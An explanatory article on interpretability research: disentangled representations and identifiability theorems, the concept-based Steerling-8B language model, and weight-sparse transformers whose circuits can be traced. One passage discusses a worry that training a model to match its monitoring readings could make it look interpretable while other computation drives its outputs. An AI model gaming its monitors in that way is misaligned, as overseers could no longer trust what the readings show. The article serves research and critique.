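The usual tool is the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced. One network, the encoder, turns a picture into a short list of numbers, and another, the decoder, redraws the picture from them. The encoder doesn't give exact values. For each number it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. The β-VAE trains both networks to maximise

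average of log p(x|z) − β × KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Here *x* is the picture, *z* is the list of numbers, q(z|x) is the encoder's bell curves, and p(z) is a set of independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's curves are from p(z). For a single number whose curve has mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

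A number that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture adds no penalty, but it also contains no information about the picture. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds a penalty of about 3.8 when β is 1, as in the original VAE, and about 15 when β is 4. With a high β, it is therefore worth storing information in a number only if doing so improves the redrawing a great deal. Higgins and colleagues expected this penalty to make the model store each independent factor in its own number, because that is an efficient way to store them.

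On the shapes, the β-VAE largely learned to represent each factor separately. The test used pairs of pictures that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. A simple classifier then predicted the shared factor from the differences between the two representations. It was right 99.23% of the time with β at 4 and 61.58% with the original VAE.

*A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that raising β to separate the factors also makes reconstruction worse. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes this to information lost in the narrower bottleneck. Factors that affect few pixels tend to disappear first. For example, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes some models with β at 4 that left out a cube's rotation and drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place. If β is too high, the factors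 also become mixed again, because the network has to pack several of them into too little space.

### Why pictures alone are not enough

Suppose size *s* and horizontal position *h* are independent and, after rescaling, each follows a standard bell curve. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (s + h)/√2 and v = (s − h)/√2.

The new numbers *u* and *v* are also independent and follow standard bell curves. If each picture is a point on a chart of *s* and *h*, the points form a round cloud, which looks the same after the turn. A decoder that turns the axes back before drawing produces exactly the same pictures from *u* and *v*, so nobody could tell from the pictures which pair of numbers the computer had used. But raising *s* by 1 changes both *u* and *v* by about 0.71, so neither measures size alone.

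*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem arises for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to rearrange such factors so that every new number depends on every old factor while the overall distribution stays the same. Bell curves are the easiest case, but the result also covers evenly spread factors. Two of these form a square cloud, which a 45-degree turn would visibly change, but more complicated rearrangements leave it unchanged. Learning disentangled representations without labels therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

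A method might still happen to favour the right axes in practice. To test how reliably this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using the β-VAE and five related methods at six settings each, with 50 random starts, on seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random start, so a good run with a bad setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good setting.

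Anyone with labels could pick out the lucky runs, but none of the label-free measures tested did so reliably. (Higgins and colleagues had themselves suggested using a few labels to choose β.) Borrowing settings from a labelled dataset didn't help much either. These settings did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and score stayed the same, but in only 59.3% when the dataset changed and 54.9% when both changed.

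Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations reduce the number of labelled examples needed for later learning, by comparing accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer examples. This is fairly weak evidence against a benefit from disentanglement, since few of the models were well disentangled. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores sometimes identify different models as disentangled.

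### Extra information that fixes the axes

To recover *s* and *h*, a method needs information that distinguishes them from *u* and *v*. Suppose the pictures come from two days, and on the second day sizes vary twice as much while positions vary as before. Size and position are independent on both days, but *u* and *v* have a correlation of 0.6 on the second. A method that requires independence on each day can therefore reject the turned axes *u* and *v*. If positions had also varied twice as much, *u* and *v* would have been independent on both days too, and the method could not have rejected them.

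Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that many identifiability theorems, which state when data and assumptions determine a representation, rest on the same quantity. It is the difference in log probability between two conditions. In the example it equals

log p(s, h | day two) − log p(s, h | day one) = 3s²/8 − ln 2,

which depends on size alone. A rival representation that produces the same pictures on both days has to preserve this difference, and the remaining work is to find out which rearrangements can.

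Other kinds of information can also fix the axes:

| Extra information | Why it rules out *u* and *v* | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A few labels | Size labels match *s* and neither mixture | Somebody must already know the factors |
| Pairs of pictures that differ in few factors | A change in size alone moves one correct number but both mixtures | Somebody must make or find such pairs |
| Time or another recorded variable | The factors change with it in different ways, as in the two-day example | The conditions must differ enough |
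| Interventions | An experiment that affects only size alters both mixtures | Somebody must be able to act on the system |
| Sparsity | When most factors are absent from a picture, mixtures are non-zero more often | Most factors really must be absent most of the time |

Some theorems need no extra data and instead make assumptions about how factors act on the picture. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) does not assume that the factors are statistically independent, and *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) relies on a condition called functional orthogonality. Neither contradicts the impossibility theorem, which applies only where no such assumption holds.

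### One theorem and its conditions

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish between getting the same representation from every training run and getting the true factors. Their theorem about the true factors has these conditions:

- The factors are independent and do not follow bell curves.
- Different factor values give different pictures, and a small step in any direction changes the picture smoothly and by nearly the same amount everywhere.
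- The decoder also nearly preserves distances.
- The autoencoder redraws every picture perfectly.

The learned numbers then match the true factors except for a small error and a rotation. A standard method called independent component analysis (ICA) finds the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the numbers unknown. The conditions exclude the rearrangements described above that bend or stretch the factors, because these would distort distances too much. They also make rotations detectable, because the factors do not follow bell curves.

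Sliding a white square one pixel to the right changes one strip of pixels on each side, wherever the square is, so position satisfies the distance condition. But sliding a large square changes more pixels than sliding a small one, so when size also varies, distances are preserved only roughly and the guarantee is looser.

On four benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA scored 0.65 on a measure of how closely each number in the representation tracks a single factor, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE and 0.39 for the autoencoder alone. Nelson and colleagues used labels to choose the models, so a user without labels may not reach these scores.

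They also applied ICA to a large model of microscope images, hoping to separate biological effects from differences between laboratory batches. They then tested how well a classifier recognised cells in which researchers had altered a gene, using plates it had not seen in training. Its AUC rose for all six genes, by 0.012 to 0.067, though more than half of each gain came from a simpler rescaling step before ICA. The method therefore helps on real data, but nobody knows the true factors in these images, so the gains don't show that ICA found them.

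Sparsity also leads to a unique representation only under certain conditions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study sparse autoencoders, the post hoc tools for reading hidden states. They prove that two sparse autoencoders can have identical sets of units and reconstruct equally well, yet use different units for the same input. The solution becomes nearly unique if reconstruction is good, units that occur together are distinct enough, and the data contain varied combinations of units, so that no two always occur together. Retraining then gives the same units, but the proof doesn't show that those units mean anything to a person.

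### When factors affect one another

Factors are seldom independent outside artificial datasets. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the factors and how they influence one another, usually from data collected under different interventions. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that earlier theorems relied on to show that every factor can be recovered separately. Each intervention must affect only one factor and cut it off from its causes. Interventions must come in matched pairs, and the two in a pair must differ enough. The samples must be independent, and the number of factors must be known in advance.

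Their own theorem doesn't require the first four conditions, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If the interventions are varied enough and together cover a group of factors, including all the causes of those factors, a method can separate the group from everything else but may not separate its members. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that the number of interventions need only grow with the logarithm of the number of factors. It also gives guarantees for finite samples, whereas most earlier theory assumed unlimited data.

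Acartürk and colleagues tested the approach on images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. When all six conditions held, typical errors in the joint angles ranged from about 7 to 27 degrees. A supervised model trained with labels for 5% of the images did about as well or slightly better, and one trained on all the labels had errors of 2 to 6 degrees. The label-free method also needed 1,000 labelled poses after training to put its numbers on the right scale. In a harder test on videos that broke all six conditions, the numbers reserved for the joints explained 61% of the variation in the angles, compared with 23% without the method's penalty.

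Methods have performed worse on real equipment than in simulation. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a test from a lamp with red, green and blue light, two rotating polarisers and a camera. The researchers controlled five factors, which were the settings of the lamp and the polarisers. A method based on interventions reached an average correlation of 0.891 with the true factors on simulated images but only 0.285 on real ones. The most likely reason for the drop is that the simulated images, though they looked much like the real ones, left out the noise from the flickering lamp and the sensors.

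A method that uses the order of events in time failed on both kinds of image. Another, which compared camera images with sensor readings, recovered the lamp's colours but missed the polariser angles, even though separate sensors recorded those angles almost directly. An ordinary supervised network recovered all five factors from the images, so the images did contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues tested only three methods and could not rule out that other settings would have helped. Still, it is hard to trust a method on hospital scans if it fails to recover five known factors in a closed box.

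### Independent is not the same as understandable

Even a good score may not mean that a method found the factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the common scores on representations they had built. When the true factors were strongly correlated, the correlation score reached 0.97 for representations that mixed those factors. Another popular score was perfect for a representation that had lost nine of ten factors.

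Joshi and colleagues also describe an electrical circuit with a temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and current times resistance gives the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A representation with all four numbers is correct, and so is one with only temperature and current. Which is better depends on what the user wants to do, so it can't be proved from the data alone.

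The model also doesn't name the factors it separates, so Higgins and colleagues named them by changing one number at a time and looking at the redrawn pictures. On photographs of celebrities, changing one number turned an elderly man into a younger woman. The model had stored age and sex together, perhaps because they were correlated in the photographs. On the simple shapes, the model used two numbers for rotation. Their values repeated every quarter turn for a square but only every full turn for a heart, so a reader would have to know the shape to work out the angle.

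Looking at redrawn pictures tests only the decoder. Testing the encoder requires the alignment test that Barbiero and colleagues require of named concepts. For size, this means enlarging the shape in the input and checking how its encoding changes. Unlabelled concepts in a language model, such as those in Steerling-8B, need a similar check. Someone has to choose the change and judge the result, so a representation learned without labels still needs human work before anyone can read it.

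## Can a language model be made to predict through named concepts?

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier does. It may have to continue a recipe, a contract or a proof, and it chooses each token from about 100,000 possibilities.

Two earlier designs were less ambitious. In 2023, John Hewitt and co-authors introduced Backpack language models, which store several "sense vectors" (lists of numbers) for each token. The model predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the tokens so far. People can look up which words each sense of "bank" makes more likely, but the senses have no names, and a large network that nobody can read computes the weights. In 2025, Sun and co-authors built language models with a bottleneck of named concepts. They defined the concepts for each dataset with ChatGPT's help, using categories such as world, sport, business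 and technology for news stories. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rates the quality of such labels highly but finds the lists far too narrow for a general model.

The company Guide Labs released a much larger model of this kind, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. It has about 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

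### Labelling the training text

Nobody could label a trillion words by hand, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages:

1. A program cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small, an existing language model, gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags. A passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon got tags such as "gaming", "mechanics" and, for its tone, "informative".
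2. Another program sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. It discarded about 17,000 clusters that Mistral-Small rated as incoherent. Mistral-Small named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added about 130 labels for tone, demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment.
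3. A smaller model learned to assign these labels and then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion chunks.

The final labels are usable but rough. Mistral-Small rated how well labels fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present". Labels taken from the original tags averaged 3.50, while those predicted by the smaller model, which Steerling learned from, averaged 2.94.

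A language model can also give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster. To check for this, Guide Labs showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in the chunks labelled with a concept, without showing them its name. Of their ratings, 55% called the list a recognisable concept, 27% called it borderline and 17% called it incoherent. The people also wrote their own names for the lists. Eight raters then scored names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from:

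| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject catalogue | 2.08 |

The names are therefore at least as good as the ones people write from the same words. But the raters judged the names against words from the labelled text. The test would have given the same result if Guide Labs had never trained Steerling, so it can't show that a variable inside the model matches its name.

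### A score that adds up

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. For each position, a 32-layer transformer (the standard network for language models) produces a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model has a list of weights W_y for each possible token *y* and computes the token's logit as h · W_y, the sum of the products of matching numbers.

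Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. A small network gives each concept an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies this by the concept's own vector Kᵢ and adds up the results. The second part, û, works in the same way for 101,196 unnamed concepts, with activations uⱼ and vectors Uⱼ, which the model develops during training. The residual ε is whatever remains of *h*. The logit of token *y* is therefore

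ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y.

Suppose the model is completing "Your loan application has been …", the hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the weights for "refused" are also (2, 1). The logit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and it might divide like this:

| Part | Activation × vector | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| "Consumer lending" | 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0) | 2.0 |
| "Formal tone" | 0.8 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 |
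| An unnamed concept | 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4) | 1.0 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 5.0 |

Setting "Formal tone" to zero while keeping the other parts fixed lowers the logit by exactly 1.2. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once, so such a list stays manageable in length.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design without the residual, in which every prediction had to pass through concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were tested on HellaSwag, which requires a model to choose the most plausible ending to a passage. Accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so the loss was large, and Guide Labs kept the residual.

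### Making the model use its concepts

The three parts always add up to *h*, so a model trained only to fill in hidden tokens could leave the concepts empty, put everything in the residual and predict just as well. Guide Labs therefore adds three losses to the usual one, all with equal weight.

The concept loss compares the named activations with the Atlas labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the program first combines the activations kₜ at all the tokens:

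chance that the concept occurs in the chunk = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ).

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928, so one token with a high activation is enough to make the combined value high. Ismail and colleagues say that a missing label means "unknown" rather than "absent", but their loss penalises the model for detecting any concept without a label. If Atlas failed to label a concept that was present, training pushes the model to miss it too.

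The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to match whatever the correctly labelled concepts leave unexplained. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't store the same information. Training also deletes some of the unnamed part at random, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% later, so any important information stored there may be lost.

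The program also tries to limit leakage by replacing the predicted activations with the correct labels early in training, so that the output layer can't learn to use extra information hidden in the activations. Later it does this only half of the time, and by the end of training not at all, because the model won't have labels when people use it.

Because Steerling is trained to fill in hidden tokens, it also learns to handle the marker for a hidden token, which can stand for an absent word. The same is true of the RoBERTa models that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar trained. Steerling's scores for prompt words come from integrated gradients, which follow a path from this marker to the word. Training never includes a blend of the two, so strictly only the ends of the path match inputs used in training, although Guide Labs says the whole path does. Replacing the word outright with the marker avoids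 blended inputs.

Steerling can also list training passages that resemble its output. Guide Labs says only that these passages are similar to the output, not that they influenced it. The comparison also relies on another model, which produced the stored representations of the passages, and on a small network that translates between the two models' representations.

### Five conditions

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures five things about a given kind of explanation:

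- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when somebody changes a variable.
- **Validity:** training prepared the model for such changes.
- **Interpretation:** the description of each variable is accurate.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest.

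Nativeness is close to the causal test that Gao and colleagues proposed, and agreement is close to faithfulness. A model could meet the first three conditions even if all 33,732 of its concept names were meaningless. The definition applies only to the chosen kind of explanation, and Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

For concept scores, the sum guarantees nativeness, and it guarantees agreement for changes made at the last step. The other three conditions depend on how training went, so they have to be measured.

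### How much do the named concepts carry?

The main figure for coverage is the concept contribution:

( |k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| ) / ( |k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y| ).

In the loan example, the contribution is (3.2 + 1.0) / 5.0 = 0.84. Guide Labs reports an average of 0.876 for Steerling on held-out text. The figure pools named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts in the example added 0.2 and the unnamed one 4.0, the contribution would still be 0.84, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the names. The June 2026 report gives no separate share for the named concepts. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), also pooled the two in its figure of over 84%.

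Two things suggest that the unnamed share is large. In one of the 1.5-billion-parameter tests, Guide Labs restricted only the vectors of the unnamed concepts, to save memory, and the contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. The labels also describe whole chunks, so a label for consumer lending or formal tone applies equally at every position in a chunk, but the model has to predict "has" at one position and "refused" two positions later. The difference must come from something else, possibly an unnamed concept, the residual, or variation in the named activations that the labels don't describe.

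Some unnamed concepts do seem to handle such details. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some for British spelling, typing errors, broken Unicode characters and the word "you" in six languages.

Even the pooled figure can overstate how much the concepts affect the prediction, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose the concepts add 4.2 to the logits of both "refused" and "approved", while the residual adds 0.8 to "refused" and nothing to "approved". The concepts contribute 84% of the logit for "refused" and 100% for "approved", but they raise both equally, so the model's preference for "refused" comes entirely from the residual.

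Removing the residual is a better test, because it shows whether the concepts are enough to produce good answers. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is the best evidence that the model's predictions pass through the concept layer. But the test keeps both named and unnamed concepts, so the obvious next step is to remove the unnamed ones as well.

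### Does it hold up at scale?

To measure the concept layer's effect on performance, Guide Labs trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with and without it, in sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The models with the layer had a somewhat higher loss for the same amount of compute, and the gap did not grow as compute increased. The smallest models are hard to compare because the concept layer made up about 89% of their parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling.

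The experiment's planned compute budgets spanned less than the three orders of magnitude that Guide Labs describes. They ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without the concept layer and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ with it, so the two groups overlap only over a factor of ten. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a decent forecast so far beyond the fitted range, but the report includes no model of Steerling's size without the concept layer, so we can only extrapolate how much the layer hurts performance at that size.

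Guide Labs also found that four measures of interpretability improved with compute: how well the model detects labelled concepts, how separate the named and unnamed parts are, the concept contribution, and how well each concept's vector matches its name. To measure this match, Mistral-Small looks at the tokens that a vector makes most likely and rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the name. Steerling scored 3.77. The follow-up *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, 2026) separates the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. Increasing model size mainly improved concept detection and the separation of the two parts, while adding text mainly improved the match with the names.

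These trends are encouraging but less surprising than they sound. Training directly minimises the first two measures and pushes the third to improve, so all three should get better with more training. Only the match with the names wasn't a direct target in these runs.

On seven standard benchmarks, Guide Labs compared Steerling with other open models of similar size:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average score |
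|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| **Steerling-8B** | 1× | **51.6** |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |

Guide Labs concludes that Steerling outperforms models with comparable budgets. LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored ten points higher with about twice the compute. Steerling's lead over two older models, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which it scored 44.4 against their 13.1 and 17.4. On the other six benchmarks it averages 52.9, slightly below LLaMA2 at 54.0 and DeepSeek at 54.6. The models also differ in their training text, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer.

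### What went wrong in training

Guide Labs is unusually open about problems in the main training run. The schedule hid a growing share of tokens as training went on, and scores on two benchmarks began to fall once it hid about half. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak.

In the last third of the run, the named and unnamed parts became entangled. Their independence loss, which had stayed near zero, rose sharply and peaked at about 2.7. Guide Labs attributes this to the combination of hiding many tokens and gradually withdrawing the correct labels. Neither effect had appeared in the small trial runs, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts from small models.

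Steering also worked poorly. To steer the model towards a concept, a program adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers while the model writes. Guide Labs tried this on 72 random concepts, and Mistral-Small scored the results from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of the text | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
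| Steering, after the main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

For about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, the activation stayed near zero however strongly the program pushed. The design allowed this because each name belongs to two separate things, a detector that reads the hidden state and a vector that writes to the output. Although the sum was exact throughout, nothing in the main run required the detector to respond to its own vector.

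A second run on 150 billion tokens addressed these problems. It hid tokens more evenly, added mathematics and code, and strengthened the separation of the parts, which reduced the independence loss from 1.907 to 1.546. Four short phases trained the model to respond to steering. One loss pushed a concept's activation towards 1 whenever a program injected that concept's vector, and another pushed the output towards words typical of the concept. Steering improved, but its combined score only came close to that of a plain prompt on the earlier version.

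### An exact sum with uncertain names

In a short post titled *Steerling-8B*, the LessWrong user simulus objected that aligning the activations with labels looks like "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the readings people use to monitor it. The worry is that training could make the readings match the labels while other computations determine what the model writes. The model would then look interpretable even though the concepts had no causal effect on its output.

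The concepts must have some effect on the model's score, because the score is the sum of their contributions. The August 2026 revision of the technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this decomposition as "algebraically exact". If "Formal tone" adds 1.2 to a logit, the model uses that 1.2 when it makes its prediction.

It doesn't answer the rest of the objection, because an exact sum is easy to get. Anyone could take an ordinary language model, invent 33,732 random vectors and activations, and call the difference between their weighted sum and the hidden state a residual. The parts would again add up exactly. Showing that Steerling's concepts match their names takes other evidence, which is mixed. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, so the activations do follow the labels. But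 the concept loss trains them to do this, and the result doesn't show what else the activations contain.

Guide Labs gives an example of leakage in which a variable named "sports" also carries information about gender. None of the four interpretability measures would detect this. The independence loss measures only linear relationships between the named and unnamed parts, so it misses extra information inside a single named activation. The second run also stops substituting correct labels, so the model finishes training under a condition that Guide Labs identifies as a cause of leakage.

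One way to settle the matter would be to train a small Steerling with the labels shuffled between chunks. Tapli and colleagues ran a similar test on image models, which kept most of their accuracy when random words replaced the concepts. If Steerling's benchmark scores and concept contribution also hardly changed, they would be weak evidence that it predicts through the named concepts. A second judge would also help, since Mistral-Small wrote the tags, named the concepts, rated the labels and scored both the vectors and the steering.

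Barbiero and colleagues, who do not work for Guide Labs, point out that a property built into a model's architecture holds for every input, while one that is only part of the training loss is encouraged but not guaranteed. Steerling's sum is built into its architecture, but only the training loss encourages activations to match their names. If only named concepts count, the model also fails their requirement that the output stay the same while the concepts stay fixed, because the unnamed part and the residual can still change the output. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* likewise classes Steerling as a residual model, though it analyses the design and doesn't test whether activations match their names. Guide Labs has published the model's weights, so outsiders can measure leakage and the share of the named concepts.

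Even perfectly named concepts would not explain the transformer below the concept layer. Suppose Steerling correctly answers that 17 × 24 is 408. The list of concepts might include "Multiplication", but that concept would fit the wrong answer 409 just as well. Whatever calculation led to 408 took place in the 32 layers that produced the hidden state, before the model split it into concepts.

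## Can a language model's internal connections be made simple enough to trace?

To explain how Steerling-8B gets from 17 × 24 to 408, someone would have to follow the numbers from neuron to neuron and find the circuit, the small part of the network that does the multiplication. This is very hard in most language models, so some researchers train models with so few connections that people can trace them.

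### Thousands of connections per neuron

Each layer of a transformer has two blocks. The attention block copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other block, called an MLP, is a set of neurons that work on one token at a time. Both blocks read the hidden state, a list of numbers called channels, and add their results to it.

In a dense network, where nearly all weights are non-zero, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel. With 2,048 channels, each neuron has 4,096 connections. Explaining why a neuron was active means sorting through thousands of contributions, many of them too small to matter alone but large when added up.

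Single neurons also seemed to have several unrelated functions. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and turned to post hoc tools such as sparse autoencoders.

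### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent tangled connections while training small transformers on Python code. After each ordinary training step, they keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. If a neuron's weights are 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and they keep half, the last two become zero. A weight set to zero can return if a later training step makes it large enough.

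The share of weights the program keeps starts at 100% and usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero at the end. Each neuron then has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread a concept over many channels.

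The researchers then looked for circuits in 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still do it. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention block, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the hidden state. The program gives every node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

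task loss + c × number of nodes switched on,

where c sets the price of a node. Nodes that are off stay fixed at their average value over the training text. The program usually aims for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

Two tests check the circuit. The first holds everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the circuit must still do the task. The second holds only the circuit's nodes at their averages, and the rest of the model should fail. The published circuits passed both tests. When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

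### Closing a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Suppose the model has read `greet("hello` and must choose between `")` and `')`.

1. The opening token, a bracket followed by a quotation mark, sets certain channels of the hidden state.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block read those channels. One is positive after either kind of mark, so it detects quotations. The other is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, so it records the type.
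3. In a later layer, an attention head (one of several units in an attention block that copy information separately) uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the type to the last token.
4. A positive value there raises the logit for `")`, and a negative value raises the logit for `')`.

In the third step, the head multiplies a fixed number for the last token, called a query, by a number for each token, called a key, which here comes from the detector. It then uses the exponential function to turn the products into shares that add up to 1. If the query is 6, the opening mark's key is 1 and nine other tokens have keys of 0, the opening mark gets a share of e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%. If the mark's type is +1, the head copies about +0.98 to the last token.

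The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections, 32 of which play no part in the task. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

### Predicting a mistake

A second circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised this should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10 tokens.

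They tested this on the whole model, with nothing removed, and it did close long nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite error. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used the circuit to predict how the full model would behave on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

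Interpreting circuits by hand is also slow. Each of the three circuits took the researchers roughly a day, even though they had picked those three because they looked simple. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

### What the sparsity costs

Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights constant, makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more possible positions for those weights.

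But Gao and colleagues estimate that wide, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Part of the reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip does this at about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for other arithmetic, and calculations with scattered non-zero weights mostly can't use the faster units.

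The researchers have not been able to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that readable models will ever match the strongest dense ones. They hope instead to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 (2020) and look for the same patterns in larger dense models.

The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators linking their hidden states. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on line endings had a weaker effect. These are early results on a dense model with four layers.

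### Does the circuit match the full model?

In February 2026, Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits. In the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then found several signs that the pruned circuits might not match what the full models compute. In one test, the "right" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which makes no sense in the sentences used. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, even though there was no reason for the model to contain one. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

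Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was positive after male names in the full model, but in the pruned circuit it was negative after female names. An attention head focused on the name in the full model, but in the pruned circuit it spread its attention evenly over all the words.

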